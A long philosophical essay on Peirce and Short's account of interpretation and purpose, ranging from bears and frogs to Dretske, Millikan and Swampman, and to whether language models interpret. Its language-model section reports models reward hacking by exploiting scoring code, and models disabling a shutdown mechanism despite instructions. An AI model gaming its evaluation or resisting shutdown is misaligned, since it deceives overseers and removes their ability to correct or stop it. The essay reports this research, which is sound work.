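In a passage quoted in Semioticon's *The Philosophic Significance of Signification*, Peirce defines the working of a sign as a cooperation of exactly three subjects that cannot be broken down into actions between pairs. Short's definition adds a fourth element, the purpose.

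Short admits that this may upset some readers, but sees no other way to make sense of Peirce's later theory or to explain how signs and thoughts can be about things. Short adds that Peirce thought any relation among more than three things reduces to simpler ones, so adding a fourth element is consistent with Peirce's system. The definition supports this reply, because each clause relates only three of the four things: (a) the response, the sign and the purpose; (b) the response, the sign and the object; (c) the object, the response and the purpose.

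Liszka disagrees with Short about the interpretants but thinks Short's account of purpose is plausible and keeps to the spirit of Peirce's system. *Re-Thinking the Pragmatic Theory of Meaning* (Liszka 2009) also argues from Peirce's pragmatism that the working of signs and goal-directed systems are integrally related. Someone who thinks Short has misread Peirce could still accept the definition, since premise 3 requires a good account of interpretation, not necessarily Peirce's.

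### When the log is empty

Even if there are no grubs in the log, the bear interprets the smell as a sign of grubs, because clause (c) requires only that grubs *would* make the clawing suitable. Short designed the definition to allow for this. Misinterpretation is a form of interpretation, so a definition that made every interpretation correct would be useless.

The bear can be wrong in two ways. The smell may still be a real but fallible sign of grubs, and this log has none. Short calls this taking a false or misleading sign at face value. Or the connection may have disappeared since the habit formed, perhaps because something inedible now causes the same kind of rot. The bear then takes the smell for a sign of grubs when it no longer is one.

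We can therefore ask what makes something a sign, whether or not any creature takes it as one. The answer can't depend on how hungry a particular bear is. A starving bear may be justified in following a faint smell that a well-fed bear should ignore, just as hunger changed what the startled deer should do.

It would be odd to say that the faint smell became a sign when the bear got hungry. Short therefore says that X is a sign of O if X is actually related to O, or X's type to O's type, in a way that could justify interpreting X as a sign of O for some *possible* purpose, even if nobody ever interprets it. Short accepts that, on this definition, even a very weak correlation makes one thing a sign of another, because we can always imagine a creature desperate enough to rely on it. Signs are therefore everywhere, so we can learn little about minds from the existence of signs, and interpretation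 is the more demanding notion.

Different creatures can also interpret the same sign in different ways. The smell of a fox makes a foxhound run upwind, a rabbit run downwind, and a man who knows the smell think "Fox!" All three responses have the same object, the fox, although it is prey to the hound and a predator to the rabbit.

### Reference to what is absent

The empty log brings back Brentano's problem. If there are no grubs in it, what does the bear's clawing have to do with grubs?

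Short first gives a grammatical test for intentionality, or aboutness. "The bear is eating grubs" implies that there are grubs for it to eat, but "The bear is looking for grubs in the log" doesn't imply that there are any in the log. Short calls a verb intentional if, like "look for", it takes an object but doesn't imply that the object exists. Something has intentionality if we can't fully describe it without such a verb. "Seek", "flee" and "signify" are also intentional verbs. A smell, for example, can signify grubs that aren't there. By this test, both signs and purposeful behaviour have intentionality.

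A test doesn't explain how this is possible. Short explains it with an old puzzle about what a speaker is referring to when they say "There is a bird in that bush" and the bush is empty. The bush exists, and so do birds, and the speaker has wrongly said that one of them is in the bush, so the sentence doesn't have to be about a bird that doesn't exist. The speaker can be wrong in this way because words like "bird" and "in" are general and can apply, correctly or not, to whatever is there.

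The bear's behaviour is similarly general, in that it selects for a type of outcome, getting grubs. Grubs exist elsewhere, but there are none in the log the bear is searching. We can say that the bear is looking for grubs without supposing that it is related to a particular grub that doesn't exist.

The comparison holds only in part. "Bird" already means something when the speaker uses it, but the bear's clawing has to acquire its type. For Short, the type comes from the two levels of selection that purposeful action requires, the bear's own and evolution's. Short thinks mistakes are possible only when both levels are present, and that nothing is about anything unless mistakes are possible. This is why the heart has a purpose but isn't about anything.

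Human purposes can even include things that have never existed. For centuries people tried to construct a square equal in area to a given circle using only a straightedge and compass, which is impossible. Short says they were still selecting for that outcome, because they rejected every attempt that failed. An animal without language is probably more limited, because its interpretations rest on relations that hold now or once held. It can look for grubs that aren't there, but it is hard to see how it could look for unicorns.

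Short doesn't think this explanation reduces aboutness to mechanics, and challenges anyone who does to describe seeking and fleeing fully without mentioning anything that might not exist. But a mechanist can accept most of the explanation. As with the rat's forty pellets, the type "grubs" can describe what the habit selects for without being one of its causes, and that is enough to explain how the bear can be wrong about a log.

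Short explains aboutness in terms of purpose without saying that the bear *means* to find grubs. His definition doesn't require the bear to predict grubs, want them at the moment, or know what it is doing. Adams's overtrained rats therefore seem to qualify as interpreters, since they responded to the lever because of a past connection between it and pellets. Whether they satisfy clause (c) depends on their purpose. If the habit still has the purpose for which they formed it, they were treating the lever as a sign of pellets, even though they would not have eaten any.

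The argument can therefore go straight from premise 1 to the second half of premise 3. This helps because premise 2 needed the weakest sense of "intends" to be true of everything that learns what works. But it also makes interpretation easier to achieve than intention in any stronger sense, and perhaps too easy.

### Whether the definition is circular

The definition would explain little if "rests on a relation" already meant that the creature represents the relation. Clause (b) seems to have this problem, because it allows the relation to be one that the creature merely supposes. For example, someone who sees a single magpie and expects bad luck supposes that the two are connected, and that supposition is already about magpies.

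Short acknowledges that appearances and suppositions themselves involve signs, but the simplest cases don't depend on appearances or suppositions. The bear claws the log because such smells have in fact accompanied grubs, in its own life or in the evolution of its kind, and those past events helped shape what it does now. We can state this claim about the history of a habit without saying that the bear represents anything. Short leaves readers to judge whether words such as "basis" and "justification" presuppose a mind when we apply them to animals, but they don't seem to in the bear's case.

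The definition alone doesn't settle the magpie case, because it leaves open what the supposition is about. To explain what a thought is about, Short relies on Peirce's idea that a chain of thoughts must be able to end in habits of action, which can succeed or fail. "Horses have double stomachs" is false, but it is about horses because we could test it by doing something with horses, such as dissecting a dead one. This explanation is less plausible for thoughts that nobody could act on, but such doubts concern human thinking and do not affect the bear case.

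### Whether this is interpretation or only behaviour

When a cock crows and the hens come, we say that the cock is calling them. Semioticon quotes a remark in which Wittgenstein asks whether we say this only because we are comparing the crowing with our own language, and whether it would look quite different if we imagined the crowing physically setting the hens in motion. Semioticon also describes a similar case. A male moose digs a trench, urinates in it and wallows there, and the smell brings a female. She may remember mating and feel an urge to do it again, or the chemicals may simply trigger her muscles.

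According to Semioticon, Peirce thought that signs need a purpose as well as physical causes of this kind. So finding the receptor that makes the hens move would not show that they aren't interpreting anything. We would also need to know whether they would stop coming if coming no longer did them any good. If they kept running to a loudspeaker for the rest of their lives, however little they got from it, we would have reason to doubt that they were interpreting anything.

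Short compares claims about interpretation with claims about physical causes. When someone switches on a current and a nearby compass needle moves, we say that a magnetic field deflected it. We can't see the field, but we can check the claim by switching off the current or moving the needle further away. Similarly, if the bear often tears up logs and leaves the grubs, it probably isn't looking for grubs. The claim that the bear interprets the smell as a sign of grubs could therefore turn out to be false, which makes it more than a colourful description.

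Short also separates two senses of "interpret". One is to identify something as a sign, as people do when they say "Dark clouds mean rain". Short doubts that any other animal can do this, since it requires signs for signs. The bear interprets the smell only in the sense that its response connects the smell with grubs, and it need not have any idea what a sign is.

The strongest remaining doubt is that the bear may have no thought, image or other inner representation of grubs, even though we mention them in explaining how it acquired its habit. Short allows that the bear's clawing can still interpret the smell as a sign of grubs. Someone who finds this too weak could require the bear to pass a version of the devaluation test, by leaving such logs alone once grubs had made it ill somewhere else. Short's definition counts a bear with the habit as an interpreter whether or not it passes this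 test.

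## Which organisms and machines interpret

The bear counts as an interpreter partly because it can stop searching rotten logs if it no longer finds grubs in them. Many other things respond to signals in useful ways but never change how they respond. Whether they interpret anything depends on how much correction interpretation requires and on who or what has to do the correcting.

### Signs in every living cell

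Biosemiotics is the study of signs in living things. Thomas Sebeok laid its foundations in the 1970s, and *Biosemiotics and Peirce* describes Peirce as the undisputed source of the field's idea of a sign. The Danish biosemioticians Jesper Hoffmeyer and Claus Emmeche hold that all living things interpret. In *Unthought Meets The Assemblage Brain* (2018), Hayles and Sampson debate this view, which Hayles largely shares. In her example, proteins on a cell's membrane detect bacteria and signal to the cell that the bacteria are foreign and that it should attack them.

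Hayles adds that a sign always needs an interpretant, the "someone" for whom the sign means something. Peirce calls that someone the interpreter and uses "interpretant" only for the response. The cell clearly responds, but whether it has a purpose of its own is less clear.

Short rejects extending interpretation to all life because interpreting requires the possibility of being mistaken, only purposeful action can be mistaken, and such action seems to occur only in animals. Short also thinks that a theory of signs explains much less when applied this broadly. If every chemical reaction in the bear's stomach interprets something, we learn little from hearing that the bear interprets a smell.

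A biosemiotician could reply that immune systems make mistakes, since they sometimes attack the body's own joints. Short would presumably call this a failure, like a heart stopping, rather than a mistake, because the membrane proteins don't change their response when that response does harm. Antibodies are a harder case. The body produces immune cells with a huge range of more or less random antibodies. Cells whose antibodies fit an invader multiply, their descendants vary again, and those with the best fit take over. This is trial and selection within one lifetime, and evolution selected the mechanism for the same type of outcome.

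The immune system fails Short's test only because the variation is in its cells rather than in the behaviour of the whole animal. But Short relaxes this condition for groups, and says that an ant colony acts purposefully when its ants set off in all directions until one finds food and the rest then follow its track. If a colony can act purposefully by varying what its members do, it's hard to see why a population of immune cells can't.

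Bacteria are another reason not to limit interpretation to animals. *Escherichia coli* swims straight for about a second, tumbles, and then swims off in a random direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so it swims for longer when it is heading towards food. This is almost exactly the mechanism behind purposeful action in Short's account. The bacterium can also make mistakes. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food, much as rats work for saccharin. Short's restriction to animals is best understood as an estimate of what passes the test, and the estimate seems wrong to exclude bacteria.

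### What frogs and toads can learn

Short excludes one animal response, the frog's snap at a passing fly. Frogs also snap at airgun pellets shot past them and appear unable to correct this, so Short doesn't count the snap as purposeful. On this account, the image on the frog's retina is a mechanical effect of the passing object and a mechanical cause of the snap, within an arrangement that evolution selected for catching flies. The image isn't a sign of anything to the frog, so a frog that snaps when no fly is there hasn't misinterpreted anything.

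The best support for this comes from the neurobiologist Roger Sperry's experiments in the 1940s. Sperry rotated frogs' eyes by 180 degrees. When a fly appeared above and in front of such a frog, the frog struck down and behind, and it never learned to correct its aim. Frogs are also easy to fool. *The dual rod system of amphibians supports colour discrimination* (2017) quotes a classic observation by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues that frogs treat any small moving object as prey.

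But the same paper describes feeding in frogs and toads as trainable, and there is older evidence that they learn to avoid some prey. Brower, Brower and Westcott (1960), in *Experimental Studies of Mimicry*, gave toads bumblebees and then harmless robberflies that look like bumblebees. After the unpleasant experience of eating a bee, toads refused the flies as well.

*Bombardiers and assassins* (2023) reports a similar experiment with two insects that defend themselves. Bombardier beetles spray a hot irritant, and assassin bugs stab. Each frog met one kind of insect and then the other:

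| | Frogs that attacked when they met it first | Frogs that attacked when they met it second |
|---|---|---|
| Assassin bug | 21 of 23 | 8 of 20 |
| Bombardier beetle | 15 of 20 | 5 of 23 |

Of the 12 frogs that broke off their attack as soon as their tongues touched the assassin bug, nine then ignored the beetle. A full stomach doesn't explain this, though it might explain why the five frogs that swallowed the bug also ignored the beetle.

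In *Mimicry between adult rove beetles and assassin bug nymphs with unequal defenses* (2025), 14 of 24 pond frogs ignored a rove beetle after meeting a young assassin bug. Thirteen of them then ate a mealworm, so they were still willing to hunt. Some of the 14 might have ignored the beetle anyway, since two of the 24 had ignored the assassin bug at the start.

Toads can also learn to snap for a reward. *Temporal Profile of Brain Gene Expression After Prey Catching Conditioning* (2020) describes toads that had to snap five times at a film of a cricket before the experimenter gave them a real one. In a preliminary experiment, their performance changed significantly between two sessions of six trials. This alone doesn't show that they had learned that snapping brought the cricket, because pigeons will peck a lit key that has been paired with food even when pecking has no effect on whether food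 comes.

Short's claim about frogs depends on their being unable to correct their snapping, but they can correct at least some of it. They can change which things they snap at, though they apparently can't correct their aim. By Short's test, a frog that refuses a beetle after a bad encounter with a similar bug is interpreting the beetle's appearance, though it may never interpret the position of the image on its retina. So we should apply the test to particular responses rather than to whole species.

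### Hayles on choice

Hayles sets a much broader boundary. *Cognition Everywhere* (Hayles 2014) reserves "thinking" for conscious creatures and applies "cognition" far more widely. Termites follow simple rules and one another's scent trails, and in doing so build a mound that protects the colony. Hayles says the mound has an "intention toward" protecting the colony, though no termite has a plan for the mound. This is closer to having a purpose than to intending anything. A glacier has no such direction, because it can't choose a shady valley over a sunny one.

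Hayles's book *Unthought* (2017) defines cognition as a process that "interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning". Since the definition already contains "interprets" and "meaning", it has to rely mostly on a further requirement, choice, to identify what interprets. In *Algorithm, Thought, and the Humanities*, a review of the book, Punday (2018) explains that Hayles uses "choice" to mean programmed selection among alternatives, not free will. A tree chooses in this sense when its genetic program leads it to move its leaves to catch more sunlight.

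Sampson's own examples show why this sense of choice is too weak. He suggests that a storm that changes direction with the temperature of the sea is also deciding something, though without intention. The storm's path depends on its circumstances, as the position of the leaves does. Hayles needs to say what the tree has that the storm lacks. The obvious answer is that evolution selected the leaf movements because they catch light, but evolution also selected the heart's tendency to beat faster during exercise. Choice in this sense therefore doesn't distinguish acting for a purpose from merely having one.

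Hayles keeps her terms broad so that she can use one vocabulary for both the people and the computers in systems such as air traffic control, where each constantly acts on information from the other. That is a reasonable aim, but a shared vocabulary doesn't show that a control tower's computer interprets a signal in the sense premise 3 requires.

Hayles has also changed her position on meaning. In 2014 she wrote that for nonconscious cognition "meaning has no meaning". By 2018 she held that computers produce meanings for themselves. Her main evidence is the if/else command, which makes a program do one thing if certain conditions hold and something else if they don't. She thinks such a decision anticipates its consequences and so creates meaning for the system.

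### Whether a branching program chooses

The most serious criticism of Hayles is that a branching program makes no choice of its own. Suppose a trading program contains the rule "if the price falls below 90, buy; otherwise wait". The programmer thought about what would happen after buying at 89, but the program only compares two numbers and will keep buying at 89 until the account is empty.

The problem is that no result of buying can change the rule. Determinism isn't the problem, since animal brains may be deterministic too. Hayles mentions that many trading algorithms have several strategies and use whichever gives the best result. If a program tries out its strategies and drops the ones that lose money, it corrects its behaviour as the value learner does. The criticism therefore counts against treating branching as a mark of interpretation, but not against every program.

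Marques, in *Writing with Automated Machines* (2018), accepts that even a deterministic program interprets when it selects among options. As a compromise, she suggests saying that the program handles information and reserving "meaning" for what human readers find. This avoids some confusion about meaning, but it still counts the thermostat as an interpreter.

Hayles (2019), in *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages*, discusses *Taroko Gorge*, a program by the poet Nick Montfort that fills the slots in lines of nature poetry with randomly chosen words. She grants that the program understands nothing of what the words mean, but credits it with a belief that the screen will respond to its commands, a desire to fulfil its functions and an intention to execute its code. A belief that the screen works should make some difference to what the program does when the screen stops working. But if someone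 unplugged the screen, the program would presumably go on composing lines as before.

Hayles makes a stronger point when she says that computers increasingly learn about the world through sensors and act on it. Short calls it a platitude that people give a computer's operations their meaning. But Short also notes that, under some theories that tie meaning to causes and effects in the world, a robot that could sense and act would not need people to supply its meanings.

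### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett doubts that there is any deeper fact to find in these cases. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes how we can predict something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. A chess player can predict a computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict in this way really has beliefs and desires, because that is all there is to having them. The same approach works for a thermostat, but we gain little from it because the mechanism is just as easy to describe.

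Short objects that Dennett can't defend purposes while treating talk of them as a game of "as if". This seems too harsh, because Dennett also holds that the patterns we find in this way are objective. Someone who predicted the chess game atom by atom could get every move right and still miss that several other moves would have saved the queen just as well. Short made a similar point about the cats in their boxes.

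The intentional stance does not make all the cases alike either. If we assumed that Sperry's frogs wanted flies and could learn from their misses, we would expect them to correct their aim, and we would be wrong. Dennett can therefore accept every experimental difference between a frog, a bear and a thermostat. He would say that once we know all these differences, the only question left about whether the frog *really* interprets anything is which differences we want the word "interprets" to mark. This is persuasive for *E. coli*, since we know in detail how it steers.

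### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that predicts text, and its developers usually train it in two main stages. In the first, an algorithm goes through a vast amount of existing text and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the word that actually came next. At this stage, the model learns from examples rather than by trial and error.

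Reinforcement learning is closer to trial and error, because the model produces its own answers and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to good ones, which is a version of the law of effect. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem and two are right. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers 0, the average score is 0.25. One simple method raises the probability of each right answer with a strength of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and lowers the probability of each wrong one with a strength of 0.25.

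Natural selection can make frogs better at catching flies without any individual frog improving, if the better hunters leave more offspring. Hayles describes a computer version of this process, the programs John Koza uses to design electric circuits. They generate many circuits, test them, combine the best and repeat this for hundreds of generations, but no individual circuit learns anything. By contrast, a network trained by reinforcement learning resembles the cat, because the network itself changes and its later answers depend on how its earlier ones turned out.

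However, developers usually stop adjusting the weights before they release a model, and then run many copies of it at once. For a copy that starts work today, training happened before it existed, as evolution did for the frog. So whether training corrects the type or the individual depends on whether we count the individual as the network throughout its history or as one copy doing one job.

Short says explicitly that correction during "an artifact's construction" doesn't make the artefact act purposefully. On this view, training doesn't make a model act purposefully either, because it is part of how developers construct the model. But it's much harder to say when construction ends for a network than for a chair. Developers could resume reinforcement learning every night, using the successes and failures of the day's work, with the same process they used before release. If the network's own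 attempts determine how it changes, calling the process "construction" isn't enough reason to deny that the network learns. The only remaining reason is Short's exclusion of artefacts, which he doesn't explain.

### Correction within one task

A model can also correct itself without any change to its weights. Suppose a user asks a model to write a program, and the program stops with an error about a missing file. The model creates the file and runs the program again. If the same error appears, the model may check where the program is looking, find that the folder's name is misspelt, and fix it. The text the model is working from includes a record of what it has already tried.

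This example seems to fit all three clauses of Short's definition of interpretation. The model created the file in response to the message, for the purpose of getting the program to run. That response was based on a connection the model learned in training between such messages and missing files. If the file had been missing, creating it would have helped. It wasn't, so the model misinterpreted the message and then corrected its mistake.

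The model may well have learned to fix programs by imitating people, but its next step can still depend on whether the last one worked. The bear's ability has a history too, so the model's history alone doesn't count against it. A sceptic's objection that the model is only continuing the text as people who fix programs usually do would be much stronger if it repeated the usual steps regardless of the results. An experimenter could check this by secretly repairing the program and seeing whether the model stops looking for the fault. Ward and colleagues propose this kind of test for intentions.

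Short's two levels of selection must also share a type of outcome. Even if we accept training in place of evolution, the outcomes may not match. The user wants a program that works, while training may have rewarded programs that pass tests. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described models that got high scores by exploiting the scoring code instead of doing the task. One of them searched for the answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned it as its own. A high score is the outcome that explains such a model's behaviour, and an error message is a sign of an obstacle to that score.

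Short holds that thinking begins when a creature becomes able *not* to act. It hesitates, so it must represent the alternatives, and it interprets signs by means of further signs instead of responding at once. Short adds that thinking can be done aloud. Many language models now write out several approaches to a problem and reject some before they answer. Setting aside Short's exclusion of artefacts, this would count as thinking by Short's standard if what the model writes affects what it then does. Experimenters can test whether it does by altering the written reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

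### Whether the goals are the model's own

The user supplied the goal in the programming example, so the model might have a purpose only as a hammer does, because someone uses it for something. Researchers have looked for goals that depend less directly on instructions.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The larger models' choices were more consistent with a single scale of value, and the paper concludes that value systems emerge as models grow. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives reason to doubt this, because it found that models' answers to surveys of cultural values changed considerably with the way the questions were presented. A preference that changes in this way is unlikely to be a goal. Even a consistent stated preference may not guide what a model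 does.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models a series of simple problems and let them discover that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when instructed not to interfere with it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) investigated an early version of this experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. When they made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the models they tested stopped resisting. They concluded that the models had been trying to complete the task rather than preserve themselves. Schlatter and colleagues also found that the wording of the instructions had a large effect.

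The evidence for an independent goal of survival is therefore weak. But even in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation, the models remove an obstacle because it would stop them from finishing their task, which a hammer can't do. The soldiers who ground their arms also get their goal from someone else, and they still interpret the officer's command. A model can likewise act for a purpose it didn't choose, as long as it changes its behaviour when that behaviour fails.

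## From intention to meaning

The soldiers who ground their arms on the officer's command act intentionally, but only the officer means anything by what he does. So the first half of premise 3, that what a creature does with an intention carries meaning, must be about something other than speaker's meaning.

### Spots, bells and drawings

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguishes natural from nonnatural meaning. "Those spots mean measles" is an example of natural meaning, and it is true only if the patient has measles. "Three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full" is an example of nonnatural meaning, and it can be true when the bus is half empty, because the conductor may have made a mistake. The conductor also meant something by the rings, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots.

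The smell that leads a bear to claw a log fits neither kind of meaning. Spots mean measles only if the person has measles, so if the log is empty, the smell didn't mean grubs in that sense, but the bear still took it as a sign of grubs. Nobody sent the smell as a message, either. The argument from learning needs a kind of meaning that can be wrong, as the bus bell's can, without anyone intending it.

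Grice also notices a third use of "mean", as in "she means to leave early", and groups it with natural meaning for convenience. So even if a rat means, that is, intends, to get food, it doesn't follow that the rat means anything *by* pressing a lever.

To explain the conductor's kind of meaning, Grice proposes conditions and looks for counterexamples. Intending to produce a belief isn't enough, because someone could leave B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder to make a detective suspect B, without meaning anything by the handkerchief. It still isn't enough if the audience is also meant to recognise the intention. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he presumably wants her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that he wants this, but he is showing her that John is dead rather than telling her.

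Grice shows what is missing by comparing two ways of informing Mr X about his wife and Mr Y. A photograph of the pair would make Mr X suspicious even if he found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would persuade him only if he took it as an attempt to inform him, since it might otherwise be a doodle. Grice concludes that a person means something by an utterance, roughly, if they intend it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. The effect can be an action, so a policeman who waves at a car to stop it means something, while one who stands in its way does not. Recognising the intention must also give the audience a reason to respond, and not just cause the response, as it would if someone blushed automatically on recognising that a grunt was intended to make them blush.

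The bear at the log meets none of these conditions. Another bear might learn from the clawing that there are grubs nearby, but the first bear isn't trying to inform it. A dog that has learned to bark at the back door until its owner opens it comes closer to meeting the conditions, because it may well be barking to affect a person. But the barking would work just as well for the dog if it operated a lever that opened the door.

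| | Intends an effect in an audience? | Intends the audience to recognise this? | Intends the recognition to help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting the handkerchief | Yes | No | No |
| Herod's presentation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Showing the drawing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The dog's barking | Perhaps | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| The bear's clawing | No | No | No |

Purposeful action therefore gives things significance for an agent, but speaker's meaning also requires a certain kind of intention towards an audience. Grice doesn't require this intention to be a conscious plan. Speakers rarely formulate their intentions, and we usually work them out from the context. For example, when a man at a fire calls for a "pump", we understand that he doesn't want a bicycle pump.

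### How learning could give a state content

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gives the most exact argument that learning what works can give an animal's inner states meaning. Meaning here is what those states represent, not what the animal communicates. Suppose a rat lives in a box with a light above a lever, and pressing the lever brings food only when the light is on.

1. A certain state of the rat's brain, C, occurs when the light is on. C *indicates* that the light is on, which for Dretske means that, given C and normal background conditions, the light is certain to be on.
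2. At first C has no effect on pressing. The rat presses now and then for other reasons, and the presses it makes while in state C bring food.
3. Reward strengthens the link between C and pressing until C causes the rat to press. C gains this control because it indicates the light. If C had indicated the position of the rat's tail instead, presses made during C would have paid no better than the rest.
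4. C now has the function of indicating the light, much as the heart has the function of pumping. A state with the function of indicating something represents that thing.

C can't indicate that the light is on when it is off, just as the spots can't mean measles in a patient who doesn't have measles. But things can fail to perform their functions. If a reflection later puts the rat into state C while the light is off, C represents the light as being on, and the rat presses but gets nothing.

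Dretske also wanted to explain how content could affect behaviour. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the word she is singing plays no part in breaking it. The contents of our beliefs might be just as irrelevant to what we do. Dretske answers by distinguishing what triggers a movement from what established the connection that produces it. The light coming on explains why the rat presses at ten past three. What C indicated during training explains why C makes the rat press rather than groom itself or do nothing.

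This is why the connection has to form during the animal's own life. If evolution had fixed it, the rat's genes would explain why C leads to pressing, and C would lead to pressing even if this rat had never experienced the light together with food. Learning therefore has much the same importance in Dretske's account as in premise 1.

The value learner, which stores only a number for each action, could satisfy all four steps if it kept separate numbers for pressing in the light and in the dark. Its state would represent the light, but the learner would still have no information about the food. So an animal can have states with content without intending anything in the stronger sense. The four steps mention correlation, reward and control, but not experience. Someone who agrees with Solms that reward works only by being felt would say experience enters at step 3.

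The weakest point in Dretske's account is its strict definition of indication. Suppose food is worth 10 to the rat and the effort of a press subtracts 2. Pressing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of food is above one in five. If the light is on only one time in three when the rat is in state C, a press during C is worth an average of 10/3 − 2, or about 1.3, and the rat should learn to press. C would come to control pressing without ever having indicated the light in Dretske's sense. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but in a way that points towards a better theory.

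An obvious fix is to require only that C makes the light more likely. The rest of the argument would still hold, because reward can recruit an unreliable state. But an unreliable state is weakly correlated with many things, so correlation would do less to determine which of them it represents.

### What the user of a sign needs

American philosopher Ruth Millikan's 1984 account avoids this difficulty by starting from whoever or whatever uses the sign. Beavers slap the water with their tails when something alarms them, and other beavers dive for cover. Most alarms may be false, so the slap doesn't reliably indicate danger. It still represents danger, because diving helps the beavers only when danger is present. Natural selection preserved the response because diving occasionally saved a beaver.

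This is very close to the third clause of Short's definition of interpretation, which concerns whatever would help make the response suitable for its purpose. It also fits Short's example of the startled deer, since most of the noises the deer runs from are harmless.

Millikan and Short disagree about whether an individual must be able to correct itself for its states to have content. For Millikan, a history of evolution is enough. The mechanism that aims a frog's tongue works only if there is a fly where the frog's visual system places it, so a frog with rotated eyes misrepresents the fly's position. Short would say that the frog isn't interpreting anything, since it can never correct its aim. Millikan's account requires less for content, but it gives learning no special role. Content would be common in creatures that learn nothing, and premise 1 would describe only one way to have it.

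### A copy with no past

For both Dretske and Millikan, what a state represents depends on its history. The best-known test of this idea is a 1987 thought experiment by Donald Davidson, which Millikan quotes in *On Swampkinds* (2014). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and no one notices a difference.

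Davidson thought that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and that he neither means anything by the sounds he makes nor has any thoughts. Many philosophers find this incredible. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes their view that Swampman's states obviously have content and that any theory which denies this is wrong. It illustrates the view by adapting Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice* to suggest that Swampman laughs if you tickle him.

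One reply is to accept Davidson's verdict. It is quite plausible for memory, since nobody can remember a wedding they didn't attend, but harder to accept for what Swampman sees. If he walks round a puddle, it seems strange to deny that anything in him represents the puddle.

David Papineau, who holds a theory of the same family, replies that such theories describe what representation is in real creatures, as chemistry describes what water is. Something that behaves like a thinker might not be thinking, just as a liquid can look and taste like water without being water. So our first reaction to Swampman needn't settle the matter. But the comparison works only if history makes something a representation in the way that being made of hydrogen and oxygen makes something water, and critics of these theories deny that it does.

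Defenders of the argument from learning can also reply that Swampman can learn. Once a swamp-rat, the rat equivalent of Swampman, has earned a few dozen pellets by pressing while the light is on, its brain state controls pressing because of what that state indicated, just as in any other rat. The swamp-rat therefore lacks content only until it has learned something. This reply still implies that two rats could behave identically on their first morning while only one of them represented anything, which does seem a real problem.

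Barandiaran and Rama's approach would avoid that consequence, because it bases purpose on how an organism maintains itself now. Swampman breathes and looks for food from the first minute, so things can go well or badly for him. That doesn't yet explain what his thoughts are about.

The Swampman example also can't show that content comes from present organisation and not from experience. Most people who imagine Swampman imagine someone who can feel a tickle, so he has both the organisation and the experience. To separate them, we would need to ask about a copy that had no past and felt nothing, and intuitions about that case are likely to be much weaker.

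### The poem on the beach

Five years before Swampman, the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined a similar coincidence involving words. *Against Theory, now with bots!* (Siraganian, 2021) retells the story from their 1982 essay, *Against Theory*. Someone walking on a beach finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" written in the sand. A wave comes in, and when it goes out it leaves the second stanza below the first.

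Knapp and Michaels think there are only two ways to explain this. Either some agent, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, intended the marks, or the marks are an accident, in which case they only resemble words and mean nothing. Knapp and Michaels conclude that a text's meaning is simply what its author intended.

The critic Toril Moi objects that the walker recognises the words immediately and can't then choose to see them as mere marks. Siraganian answers that anyone who reads the marks is already treating them as intended. This answer seems hasty, because a walker who was certain that the wave had made the marks could still tell a friend who knows no English that the stanza is about a dead woman. The walker would be describing what the words mean in English, without supposing that anyone had meant anything by them on this beach.

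Someone could still deny that the marks belong to English. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that only a speaker's intentions can settle such questions. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing she has seen the animal, when everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge her statement false, although it would be true if "bat" meant the sports equipment. Intention may even determine which variety of English someone is speaking. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English.

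The bat example shows that Sita's intention overrides the interpretation her listeners would find most natural, but not that words are meaningless without an intention. If a wave wrote "A bat is stuck in the window", the sentence would be ambiguous, because nothing would determine which of its two meanings was correct, but it wouldn't be meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply more generally that any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so without intentions nothing makes it a sentence of English in the first place.

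Millikan's emphasis on history suggests another way to connect words to a language. People keep using "bat" because earlier uses of it worked, and each use copies earlier ones. The wave's marks are not copies of anything, so they resemble words only as Swampman resembles Davidson, without sharing their history. A language model's words descend from earlier uses, since training fitted the model to sentences that people had written. On this view, the model's text could be English even if the wave's marks aren't, whether or not the model intends anything.

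### Machine text

Knapp and Michaels mentioned computers in their 1982 essay. They thought language without intention was impossible, so the only real issue for them was whether computers can have intentions. In June 2023, *Again Theory* (2023), Critical Inquiry's online forum on language models, returned to the essay. Katz (2023), in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, infers that, on their view, ChatGPT's output is not really text, and anyone who thinks it means something is deluded.

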